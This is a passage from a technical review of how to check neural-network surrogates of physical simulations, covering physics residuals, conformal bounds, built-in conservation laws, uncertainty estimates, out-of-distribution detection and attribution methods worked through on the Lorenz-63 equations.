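The method gives two kinds of bound, per-cell and whole-domain. A per-cell bound has its own q for every grid cell and time. On a map of 10,000 cells, a 95% per-cell bound leaves about 500 cells outside on average, even when nothing is unusual, so it cannot be used to accept or reject the whole map. For a whole-domain bound, each cell's residual is scaled by its usual size in that cell, and the largest scaled residual anywhere becomes the prediction's score. The resulting band contains the entire residual field for 95% of predictions.

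With the whole-domain bound, the user rejects a prediction if its residual leaves the band anywhere, and may then go back to the solver. The rule will reject about 5% of ordinary predictions, because the user chose that rate. The formula does not determine how many bad predictions it will reject.

Gopakumar and colleagues tested the method on the wave equation, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the equations of magnetohydrodynamics (which describe electrically conducting fluids in magnetic fields) and surrogates for fusion plasmas. They compared it with Bayesian networks and other uncertainty estimates, and with data-driven conformal prediction, but the coverage rates measure different things. For the alternatives, 95% coverage means that the true solution lies within the stated range in 95% of cases, whereas for the residual method it means that the residual lies within its range.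 The residual method's guarantee therefore does not bound how far the prediction is from the true solution.

### Wrong predictions that leave no residual

How much that omission matters depends on the equation. Waves on a string obey

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

and the solutions include sin(x − ct + φ) for any φ. A prediction that is half a wavelength out has peaks where the real string has troughs, yet its residual is exactly zero. A string that never moves also satisfies the equation.

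To rule these predictions out, the user also has to test the initial and boundary conditions. The initial condition fixes the string's starting shape and motion, and the boundary conditions fix what happens at its ends. In the rod example, temperatures of 25, 35 and 45 degrees leave no residual, but they are wrong if the ends are at 20 and 40. For a surrogate that predicts a later state from an earlier one, the check has to include the step from the given input to the first output. Otherwise it can catch only physically impossible outputs, and an output that is possible but wrong for that input may pass.

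Even with those conditions met, a small residual can go with a large error. If D is linear and u is the true solution, then

r = D(û) − D(u) = D(û − u)

so the error obeys the original equation with the residual as its source. Some equations respond strongly to a small source. Consider d²u/dx² + k²u = b on an interval of length 1, with u fixed at both ends. An error of the form sin(πx) leaves a residual of (k² − π²) sin(πx). When k is zero, an error of size 1 leaves a residual of about 9.9. When k² is 9.77, close to resonance, the same error leaves only 0.1.

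Mathematicians can sometimes prove a bound of the form

error ≤ C × residual

where C measures how strongly the equation amplifies a source. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) adds the errors in the boundary and initial conditions and obtains a guaranteed limit on the solution error without knowing the exact solution. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, prove that predictions converge to the true solution as the residual vanishes if they all lie in a compact set, which roughly means that they cannot become ever more jagged.

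A related method estimates the error itself. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) linearises the equation around the prediction and solves the linearised equation with the residual as the source, which amounts to one step of Newton's method. Its theorem requires constants for the equation's stability and curvature, fixed in advance, and applies only to predictions already close enough to the solution. Such constants are hard to obtain for the turbulent flows and global weather that surrogates often model.

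*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a statistical range for the true solution, û ± q(1 + λ|r|), where λ sets the influence of the residual r. If q is 0.1 and λ is 2, the range is ±0.1 where the residual is zero and ±0.3 where it is 1. Calibrating q, however, requires correct answers. The promised coverage rate is an average over all cases, so coverage can be lower on the difficult ones.

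### Correct solutions that leave a residual

A check can also flag a correct prediction. When a correct sine wave is sampled at six points per wavelength, its finite-difference second derivative is about 9% too small, which leaves a residual. At twenty points per wavelength, the discrepancy is 0.8%. Motion smaller than a grid cell causes a similar problem because its effects belong in the equation but its details are not in the data.

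Jabbary and Ghanavati computed the residual of the governing equations, which measures how far a flow field is from satisfying them, for 200 simulated aerofoils. Their grid is too coarse to resolve the thin layer of slow air next to the wing, and their equation omits one turbulence term, so even the correct flow fields had an average residual of 0.192. A uniform wind blowing straight through the wing had a residual of zero. One network's over-smoothed predictions had lower residuals than the correct flow fields in 160 of the 200 cases.

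Adding a test for air that moves at the wing's surface, where it should be still, did not help. The uniform wind still scored lower (0.073) than the true flow (0.187), because on a grid that coarse even the true flow has moving air in the cells beside the wall. Jabbary and Ghanavati show that no weight on this test would reverse the order. On any grid, a constant added to the pressure everywhere also goes undetected, since only pressure differences enter the equation.

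Weather models show the same pattern. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared the thickness of a layer of air with the thickness implied by its temperature. The ERA5 reference data also leave a residual, partly because ERA5 blends in observations and interpolates between levels. After ten days, the residuals of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had all fallen below that of ERA5. The researchers attribute this to smoothing, which had removed real small-scale variation along with the imbalance. FuXi had the lowest residual of the three, but the mismatch between its winds and pressures had grown to 29 metres per second above the reference.

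A rule that rejects only large residuals would accept the smoothed forecasts and the uniform wind. Flagging residuals that are either too low or too high compared with those usual in correct data would catch both, but the check would then no longer be data-free.

### Residuals as a ranking

Despite these flaws, residuals turn out to be quite good at picking out the worst predictions from a batch. Jabbary and Ghanavati split the residual into two parts to explain why:

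D(û) − b ≈ r* + L(û − u)

Here r* is the residual of the correct solution, and L describes how the residual responds to an error. When the error is large, the term containing L dominates and the residual rises with the error. When the prediction is close to the correct solution, r* dominates and the residual gives little information about the error.

On the 200 aerofoils, the residual and the true error had a rank correlation of 0.61. When a case from the worst tenth was compared with one from the rest, the residual was higher for the bad case 87% of the time. Disagreement within a five-member ensemble was higher for the bad case 89% of the time, but took about ten seconds per case. Rejecting the tenth of cases with the highest residuals gave 67% of the error reduction that a perfect ranking would have given.

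The residual is less useful for locating the error within a single flow field, where its rank correlation with the error was only about 0.2. The residual map shows a bright ring around the wing even when the prediction is good.

How well the residual tracks the error on unfamiliar inputs depends on the model. The correlation between the two was 0.31 for a weaker network tested on wing angles outside its training range. It was 0.77 for a network trained on a different dataset, of laminar flow around blocks, and tested on larger blocks than it had trained on. The equation for laminar flow needs no turbulence model. When Jabbary and Ghanavati tested an aerofoil network on a cylinder, the residual far from the body was about seven times that of good aerofoil predictions, and the predicted flow was visibly wrong.

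Data-driven conformal bounds, calibrated on familiar aerofoils with a target coverage of 90%, achieved between 90 and 94% at unfamiliar speeds and angles. The theory does not guarantee this, since the new cases differ from the calibration cases. Coverage held because the network's uncertainty estimate happened to grow with its errors.

In the aerofoil study, lowering the residual would have been the wrong way to improve a prediction, even if a high residual marks a bad one. As a learned correction repeatedly adjusted one network's output, the squared error in one wind component fell from 3.9 to 2.6 while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62. The residual was still useful for limiting the size of a single correction step. When the researchers shrank the step until it no longer raised the residual, it reduced the true error in 89% of cases, by a median of about 6%.

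### Networks with a conservation law built in

Developers can train a surrogate to satisfy a physical law by adding a penalty to the training loss for every violation, or they can build the network so that it cannot violate the law. Penalties are easier to add but weaker. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) tested both on mixtures that separate into two phases, and found that a penalty alone could not guarantee conservation in long runs, while a correction built into the output could.

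*An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) compared a built-in constraint with a penalty on a network of reactions between nitrogen oxides. Its model can predict only changes that keep the numbers of nitrogen and oxygen atoms fixed. Violations of this conservation were about a hundred times smaller than with a penalty, and nearly ten thousand times smaller than with no constraint. The penalty also made the model fit its training data far worse.

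Building a physical law into a model can be very simple. For water in a closed basin, Huang and Greenberg subtract the average change in surface height at every step, so the total volume stays fixed. For an incompressible fluid, they have the network predict a potential and compute the velocity from its curl, so the flow never creates or destroys fluid. *FluxNet* predicts how much material moves between cells and limits the amounts so that no cell goes below zero or above its maximum. The *FluxNet* paper warns that corrections applied after each step can distort local transport. Developers can also impose a law on a finished model. *WIND* did this to hold the total mass of dry air constant over a four-year simulation, without harming its short-term forecasts.

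A prediction can conserve mass and still be wrong in other ways. Huang and Greenberg trained networks to predict waves in a closed basin and ran them for 25 simulated hours. With mass conservation alone, some runs diverged to infinity. Adding rotational symmetry kept the runs finite, but the normalised error was above 1,700. Adding reflection symmetry as well reduced it to 0.14. Some runs also diverged when the networks had the same symmetries but did not conserve mass, so mass conservation helped only in combination with the symmetries.

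If a network is built so that it always satisfies a law, checking that law cannot reveal errors in its predictions. Suppose a tank surrogate calculates storage growth as inflow minus predicted outflow. With an inflow of 2.0 kilograms per second, if it predicts an outflow of 1.5 when the true value is 1.7, it calculates a growth of 0.5 and the mass budget still balances. Checking such a model requires a law that its designers did not build in, or a measurement of the outflow.

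## Uncertainty estimates and the errors they miss

A surrogate can satisfy a conservation law and still be wrong. An uncertainty estimate is a second output, usually a standard deviation or a range, that should be large where the prediction is far from the truth.

Uncertainty estimates can be the right size on average without being largest where the errors are largest. Coverage is how often the true value falls within the predicted range, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% range. Rank correlation measures whether the cases with the largest uncertainties also have the largest errors. It is 1 if the two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if larger uncertainties tend to come with smaller errors. *Uncertainty Quantification*, NVIDIA's guide to its software for physical surrogates, points out that multiplying every uncertainty by the same constant changes the coverage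 but not the ranking. An engineer needs good coverage to set a safe upper limit for a temperature, and a good ranking to choose which cases to recompute.

### Disagreement between networks

To build an ensemble, an engineer trains several networks on the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting values. For a new input, the average of the networks' outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. An alternative that needs less training computation saves several copies of one network at different points in a single training run. These copies are more alike, so the standard deviation shrinks even though the predictions have not improved.

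A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Repeated draws from these distributions give slightly different networks, and the spread of their predictions is the uncertainty estimate. The exact distribution is impractical to compute for millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. The Laplace approximation places a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat.

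Monte Carlo dropout, a more popular approximation, randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it runs. The engineer trains one network, runs it 20 to 30 times on the same input and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty estimate. The share of units switched off, which may be chosen by hand, largely determines the size of that estimate. Software normally disables dropout after training, and an engineer who forgets to turn it back on gets an uncertainty of exactly zero everywhere, with no error message.

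### Networks that predict their own variance

A network can also learn to output a variance σ² next to its prediction μ. For a true value y, training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

If the prediction is off by 2 units, this loss is lowest when σ is also 2. A smaller σ increases the second term and a larger one increases the first, so the network learns the typical size of its errors on the training inputs. The network needs only one pass per prediction. But on an unfamiliar input it extrapolates both μ and σ, and nothing forces σ to be large.

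In an ensemble of M such networks, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the predictions μᵢ. The average of the predicted variances stands for noise in the data, and the variance of the predictions stands for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks predict 20 and 24 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 1. The noise part is 1, the disagreement part is 4, and the total standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2 degrees. An ensemble whose members predict only a value gives just the disagreement, and a single network with a variance output gives just the total. Evidential networks, a newer variant, output the parameters of a distribution over both μ and σ², which yields both parts in one pass.

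### When the simulator has no noise

The term "noise" makes sense for the first part when the data are measurements that scatter. Many simulators have no scatter, so running the same steady-flow case twice produces the same field. A network trained on such data will still predict a variance above zero. NVIDIA interprets this variance as model discrepancy, the error that remains because the network cannot represent the solver's output.

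A straight-line model shows the difference. If the data follow y = x² exactly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat, at a height of 1/3. At x = 1 it is off by 0.67, and more data will not reduce this error. A variance output fitted to this line's errors would give a standard deviation of 0.67 there, which is a useful warning even though the data contain no noise. But lines fitted to different random samples of 1,000 points would differ by only about 0.02 at x = 1, so the spread of an ensemble of them would greatly underestimate the error.

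Standard Bayesian estimates have the same weakness. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) shows that the usual estimate of uncertainty in a model's parameters shrinks to zero as data accumulate, while the error from the model's limited form remains. It derives a correction that keeps the uncertainty above zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested an ensemble of interatomic potentials built to include this kind of error. These potentials are learned models that replace slow quantum calculations in predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. For crystal defects and energy barriers absent from the training data, the ensemble's spread was large where the actual errors were large.

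Labelling reducible uncertainty as irreducible can lead to bad decisions. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, Chin (2026) trained a neural operator (a network that maps a whole input field to a whole output field) on heat conduction and attributed 32% of its uncertainty to irreducible "data noise". But the training data came from a deterministic solver. Chin obtained the figure by subtracting the dropout variance from the ensemble variance, both of which measure disagreement between models. An engineer who trusted the label would conclude that more simulations could not reduce that 32%.

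### Distance from the training data

A Gaussian process makes predictions by comparing a new input with stored training inputs. A function called the kernel gives the similarity k of any two inputs, and for noise-free data the variance at a new input x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, and K holds the similarities among the training inputs. With one training input at distance d and a common bell-shaped kernel of width ℓ, this becomes 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). The variance is 0 at the training input, 0.63 one width away and 0.98 at two widths. Once the kernel is fixed, no output values enter the formula, so it measures unfamiliarity and not error.

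Full Gaussian processes become very slow on large datasets, so NVIDIA attaches a reduced version to the end of a neural network, where it compares the network's internal features with about a thousand reference points. This method needs one pass per prediction but is the hardest of the company's methods to train. In a demonstration, a surrogate trained only on fastback cars gave an uncertainty near its usual level for notchbacks, which have a similar shape, and its highest uncertainty on the extended roof and tailgate of estate cars. This is evidence that the estimate rises for unfamiliar shapes, but not that it is the right size, which the guide advises checking on held-out cases.

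A check on the input alone can run before the surrogate does. NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes a tool that reduces a car body to 22 numbers, such as its position, extent, orientation and surface area, and fits a probability distribution to these numbers across the training shapes. In the guide's example, the tool warns about a shape more unusual than 99% of the training shapes and rejects one beyond 99.9%. A car of normal proportions with an odd wing mirror could pass, because 22 numbers capture little fine detail.

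### Bounds calibrated on past errors

Conformal prediction can rank a surrogate's past errors instead of its physics residuals. It then gives a range ŷ ± q around each prediction ŷ, with the same width for every input. To make the width vary with the input, the engineer divides each past error by an uncertainty estimate σ before ranking and uses ŷ ± qσ. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) describes a version in which a second network learns to estimate the size of the errors and conformal prediction supplies a single factor for scaling those estimates.

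Raw uncertainty estimates can badly need this correction. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* tested ranges with a target coverage of 90%, based on the standard deviation of a probabilistic network's output. This standard deviation came from dropout for the Poisson equation and the convolutional network.

| Surrogate | Coverage before calibration | Coverage after calibration |
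|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional Poisson equation | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| Two-dimensional waves, convolutional network | 4.5% | 90.3% |
| Two-dimensional waves, neural operator on unfamiliar physics | 32.8% | 89.8% |
| Regional weather | 74.6% | 91.1% |
| Global weather | 71.2% | 89.9% |

The unfamiliar waves travelled at half the speed of those in the training data. Coverage held for them because the researchers had also calibrated on slow waves, which required new solver runs. In that test, the calibrated ranges were about twice as wide as ranges built from the plain errors of an ordinary network, so the probabilistic version added computation without making the ranges more useful.

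An uncertainty band with good overall coverage can still match the errors poorly in parts of a field. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) notes that a band can contain most of the true values and still be much too wide where the prediction is good. In *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, Stent and Boullé (2026) prove that, with a chosen probability, the band contains the true solution over at least a chosen fraction of the domain. An engineer could require the band to contain the true temperature over at least 95% of a circuit board's area in 90% of cases, but the remaining 5% might include the hottest component.

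The promised probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. Stent and Boullé show that the coverage varies from one set to another, following a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration set could give only 85% coverage.

### Tests on the forces between atoms

Interatomic potentials are good for testing uncertainty estimates because a quantum calculation can supply the right answer for almost any arrangement of atoms. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four 100-member ensembles, one each from resampled data, dropout, different starting values, and snapshots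 of one training run.

They then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum calculations. For graphene and graphite near their natural spacing, the true energies lay within one standard deviation of the prediction. For diamond, most lay outside. Diamond's energy should rise as it is stretched, but the predicted energy leveled off, and its standard deviation stayed small.

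Further from the training data, the uncertainty at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble, although for graphene and graphite it happened only when the team extended the range to 20%. A different architecture, the graph network SchNet, was also overconfident, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off too. The cause is still unknown. The team suspected that the networks' bounded activation functions had saturated, but the functions were also saturated near the natural spacing, where the predictions were good.

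Calibrating on familiar cases would not have fixed these ranges, because it multiplies them all by the same constant. If the error grows tenfold on unfamiliar inputs and the uncertainty only doubles, ranges that were the right width for familiar cases become five times too narrow. Kurniawan and colleagues could widen the spread by raising the dropout rate, but at 80% the network no longer learned the shape of the energy curve.

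Ensembles can rank errors poorly even on familiar chemistry. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, ran a four-member ensemble on 3.76 million held-out molecules and found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between spread and error. Using the spread to sort the molecules into reliable and unreliable halves was right for 57.6% of them, whereas calling every molecule reliable would have been right for 60%. That comparison is a little harsh because the sorting labelled half the molecules unreliable when only 40% were. A random split into halves would have been right for 50%, so the spread did carry some information.

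Mehdi and colleagues propose an alternative, PROBE, a small classifier that receives the potential's internal features and learns from past errors which predictions to trust. It was right for 71.6% of all molecules and for 93.2% of those where it was at least 90% confident, which made up 24% of the total. It adds less than 1% to the computation for each prediction, but it needs correct answers for training, and the researchers expect it to do worse on chemistry absent from the training data.

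*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) shows how much worse such methods can get. The paper tests three estimators attached to existing potentials: the distance to the nearest training examples in the network's features, a variance network, and a "shallow ensemble" of several small output layers on one shared network. On materials like those in the training data, the rank correlations for one potential were 0.26 for the distance, 0.63 for the variance network and 0.64 for the shallow ensemble.

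The harder test was to predict how strongly molecules stick to surfaces, using seven datasets the estimators had not been trained on. The best correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.76. In the basic setup, the correlation was negative on three of the seven datasets for the distance estimator and on four for each of the other two. On those datasets, a user who recomputed the most uncertain cases would have tended to pick the better predictions. Using a potential with richer features and training the estimators on more data reduced the number of datasets with negative correlations to one for each estimator. Fine-tuning on examples from the new task made all the correlations positive, but this again requires some correct answers for the task where the surrogate will be used.

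### Detecting unfamiliar flows

Coupled molecular-continuum simulation computes most of a flow with ordinary fluid equations and a small region molecule by molecule. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) studied a surrogate for the molecular region. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field, a recurrent network predicts the next compressed state, and the autoencoder expands that state back into a velocity field. The training data came from the swirling wake behind a cylinder.

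The researchers tested whether uncertainty was higher on three unfamiliar kinds of input: a part of the wake far from the training region, Couette flow (a steady flow between two plates), and random numbers. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Distant wake | Couette flow | Random numbers |
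|---|---|---|---|
| Six-member ensemble, autoencoder only | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six-member ensemble, full surrogate | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian process, autoencoder only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process, full surrogate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evidential network, autoencoder only | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Evidential network, full surrogate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Dropout, autoencoder only | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
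| Laplace approximation, autoencoder only | 0.49 | below 0.05 | 0.68 |

The ensemble worked very well on the autoencoder and poorly on the full surrogate. Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks on the output of a single autoencoder and then paired them with different autoencoders, and they think this mismatch is the likely reason for the poor result. They did not repeat the test with matched pairs, so the result is weak evidence against ensembles in general. The Laplace approximation assigned lower uncertainty to Couette flow than to the familiar wake almost every time.

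The Gaussian process has a perfect score partly because the researchers chose its kernel settings to separate the familiar flows from the unfamiliar ones. Engineers usually can't do this because they don't have examples of the unfamiliar flows they will encounter. Like the evidential network, the Gaussian process ran faster than the ensemble. It flagged Couette flow most strongly, but that flow is simple enough that a surrogate might predict it well, so some of its flags may send good predictions back to the solver.

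### Why confident errors get through

Each ensemble member's error can be written as b + dᵢ, where b is the error all members share and dᵢ is the member's own deviation. The spread measures only the dᵢ. If five members predict 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 and the true value is 130, the standard deviation is about 1.6, but the mean prediction is off by 30. Adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise but does not change b, which is why ensembles of 100 members could still be wrong about diamond.

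Ensemble members share an error when they have the same training data, architecture and loss, since all three influence how a network extrapolates. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones all underestimated Hurricane Lee's intensity because they had no examples of stronger storms. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) points out more generally that disagreement between members does not measure distance from the training data, and that several uncertainty methods for neural operators fail even on moderately unfamiliar inputs.

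Ensembles do detect errors when an unfamiliar input makes their members disagree. In the aerofoil study, a five-member ensemble picked out the worst predictions slightly better than the physics residual did. High disagreement is therefore a good reason to distrust a prediction, but low disagreement is much weaker evidence in its favour.

When an engineer computes a single number such as drag from a predicted field, its uncertainty depends on whether neighbouring points share errors. Suppose the pressure has a standard deviation of 1 at each of 10,000 points. The average pressure then has a standard deviation of 0.01 if the errors are independent, but 1 if the error is the same at every point. Surrogate errors tend to be similar across whole regions, so NVIDIA warns that combining them as if they were independent gives only a lower limit on the uncertainty in drag.

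Conformal prediction accounts for shared errors if they also occur in the calibration cases, but it guarantees coverage only on average. If 10% of designs are unusual, a 90% range could contain the true value for 95% of ordinary designs and only 45% of unusual ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%. If an optimiser then proposes mostly unusual designs, coverage will be closer to 45%.

### Reading unfamiliarity from the generating process

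Flow-matching models usually generate predictions along equally smooth paths for valid and invalid inputs. Tsakonas and colleagues developed Diverging Flows, a training method that makes the paths for invalid inputs irregular. During training, it takes a valid input and searches for a small alteration that disturbs the path as much as possible. The loss then penalises the network unless the path for the altered input departs from a straight line in speed and direction. When the model is in use, the warning signal is the distance between the actual path and a straight line from its start to its end. Calculating this distance adds about 0.8% to the computation needed for a prediction.

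They tested this on small maps of surface temperature from ERA5, forecast six hours ahead, after adding artificial hot spots to historically cold regions. The altered maps had a higher warning score than the valid ones 99% of the time, compared with 86% for a three-member ensemble and 60% for an ordinary flow-matching model using the same warning score. With a threshold set to reject about 5% of valid inputs, 1.6% of the altered ones were accepted. The forecasts for valid inputs were almost as accurate as before.

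The hot spots were physically impossible inputs, made by altering valid ones much as the training procedure does. The experiment did not include a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, which is physically possible. Such a cyclone may be harder to detect, because the method learns a boundary around the training data only from the altered inputs used in training.

### Familiar inputs and shortcuts

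A model that relies on a shortcut can represent an unfamiliar input with familiar features. Suppose a climate emulator has learned to use carbon dioxide as a proxy for sea temperature and ignores temperature itself. Its internal features then need to represent only carbon dioxide. If a user changes the temperature but leaves carbon dioxide at an ordinary level, the features also stay ordinary, and any distance from the training data computed from them is small. A check on the raw inputs could catch the unusual combination, but only if it considers the two variables together and not just the range of each. As long as the two rise together, the predictions are accurate, so even an ideal uncertainty estimate would not reveal the shortcut.

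Image classifiers offer some evidence that detection depends on what a network has learned to use. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods, including some on networks that classify skin lesions. Most methods were better at detecting stray ink marks when the ink was similar in colour to the lesions, although marks in other colours were less like what the network was trained to look at. Methods based on distances between features had the largest drop in performance on those other colours. Nobody has shown the same effect in physical surrogates, but these surrogates can use the same kind of detector.

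## Attribution methods and the physical question each one answers

Attribution methods try to measure how a surrogate uses its inputs, so they can expose a shortcut while the predictions are still accurate. However, these methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

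Much of the disagreement between attribution methods has been traced to choices built into each method, such as the reference state it uses for comparison and the value it substitutes for an absent input. Two different attribution maps can therefore both be correct. Before checking a map against known physics, a user has to know which physical quantity it corresponds to.

### One step of the Lorenz equations

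The Lorenz-63 equations, a drastically simplified model of convection in a heated fluid, are small enough to work through by hand. With the usual settings, they are

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − 8z/3

The state (x, y, z) circles irregularly around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Suppose the state is (5, 5, 20) and a surrogate predicts y a time 0.01 later. Euler's method, which holds the rate of change constant over the step, gives

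y_new = y + 0.01 [x(28 − z) − y] = 5 + 0.01 × (40 − 5) = 5.35

Assume that the surrogate reproduces this formula exactly. It then has the right physics, and any difference between its explanations comes from the methods.

The simplest explanation is the sensitivity, which machine-learning papers often call saliency. Write s₁, s₂, … for the inputs and f for the output. The sensitivity to input i is the gradient

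∂f/∂sᵢ

Here the gradients are 0.08 for x, 0.99 for y and −0.05 for z, so raising z by 1 would lower the predicted y by 0.05. These sensitivities have no baseline. Their physical counterparts are the same derivatives of the simulation, which an adjoint model computes. The gradients hold only near the current state. At z = 30, the gradient for x would be −0.02 instead of 0.08.

Input times gradient turns sensitivities into contributions, in the units of the output:

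sᵢ × ∂f/∂sᵢ

In a linear model without a constant term, this is exactly what each input adds to the prediction. For the Lorenz step it gives 0.4, 4.95 and −1.0, which sum to 4.35 although the prediction is 5.35. Multiplying out the Euler step shows why:

y_new = 0.28x + 0.99y − 0.01xz

The product term −0.01xz equals −1.0 at this state. The method includes the full term in both x's contribution and z's, so it counts the term twice.

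Input times gradient approximates how much the output changes between an all-zero input and the actual input, so the method's baseline is zero. The physical counterpart is the simulation's derivative multiplied by the state.

### Contributions that add up

Integrated gradients corrects the double counting by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline s′ to the actual input s:

(sᵢ − s′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂sᵢ(s′ + α(s − s′)) dα

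The line from a baseline of zero runs through the states (5α, 5α, 20α). Along it, the gradient for x falls from 0.28 to 0.08 and averages 0.18, so x contributes 0.9. The gradient for z averages −0.025, so z contributes −0.5. The contribution of y stays at 4.95, and the total is 5.35. The method divides the product term equally between x and z.

In general, the contributions sum to f(s) − f(s′), the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline. The physical counterpart is the same integral computed with the simulation's derivative instead of the network's.

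SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The formula averages the effect of adding input i over every order in which the inputs could be added. When absent inputs are set to zero, x adds 1.4 to the Lorenz prediction if it is added before z and 0.4 if it is added after, so its contribution is 0.9, the same as for integrated gradients.

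The two methods can disagree on other interactions. If the output were x²z, integrated gradients from zero would assign two-thirds of it to x, and SHAP would assign half. SHAP needs no gradients, but the number of sets of inputs doubles with every added input, so software usually approximates the sum. Its baseline is the state, or collection of states, that supplies the missing values.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. The table includes integrated gradients computed from the baseline (0, 0, 24), which is close to the system's long-run average and also gives an output of zero.

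| Explanation of the Lorenz step | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.05 | No meaning |
| Input times gradient | 0.4 | 4.95 | −1.0 | 4.35 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP from (0, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 4.95 | −0.5 | 5.35 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP from (0, 0, 24) | 0.3 | 4.95 | 0.1 | 5.35 |

A z of 20 lowers the prediction compared with a z of 0 and raises it compared with a z of 24. A physicist who knows that larger z reduces y here might reject the +0.1 attribution as unphysical, but it is correct for the baseline of z = 24.

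### Relevance passed back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the prediction and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and connects to neuron k with weight wⱼₖ, it contributes cⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to neuron k. The basic rule shares out the relevance R in proportion to these contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [cⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ cⱼₖ)] Rₖ

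The small number ε prevents division by values near zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and −1. With a tiny ε, the rule passes back 3 and −1. The α1β0 variant uses only the positive contributions, so it passes back 2 and 0. The γ-rule gives positive contributions more weight but keeps the negative ones.

In LRP, the rule determines the baseline, so the user does not choose it. In ReLU networks, the ε-rule gives nearly the same result as input times gradient, so its baseline is close to zero and it has the same physical counterpart. The α1β0 rule has no such close match. It can help find what drives a heavy rainfall forecast, but in a balance between heating and cooling, it would hide all the cooling terms.

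### Physical references for each family

Most studies judge explanations by whether an expert finds them reasonable. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, replaced that judgement with a calculation based on the Lorenz-63 equations. They trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead (25 steps of the numerical solver). The network achieved an R² of 0.9999 on held-out data.

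Because they knew the equations, they could also compute the tangent-linear model, the derivative of the simulation with respect to its starting state. For three inputs and three outputs, it is a table of nine sensitivities. They replaced the network's gradient with this derivative in the attribution formulas, which gave three physical references that do not depend on the network.

| Physical reference | Methods it matches | Baseline |
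|---|---|---|
| Derivative at the current state | Sensitivity | None |
| Derivative times the current state | Input times gradient, LRP | Zero, or fixed by the LRP rule |
| Derivative averaged along a line from the baseline, times the distance from it | Integrated gradients, SHAP | Chosen by the user |

Weather scientists have long used the plain derivative as a diagnostic. The other two references are new, and they have any weakness of the attribution formulas they are based on.

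Higgs and colleagues compared seven explanation methods with all three references at 500 points. One score was sign agreement, the share of entries whose sign matches the reference after removing the smallest quarter of entries. Methods scored 0.90 to 1.00 against their matched reference and 0.65 to 0.76 against a mismatched one. Random signs would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

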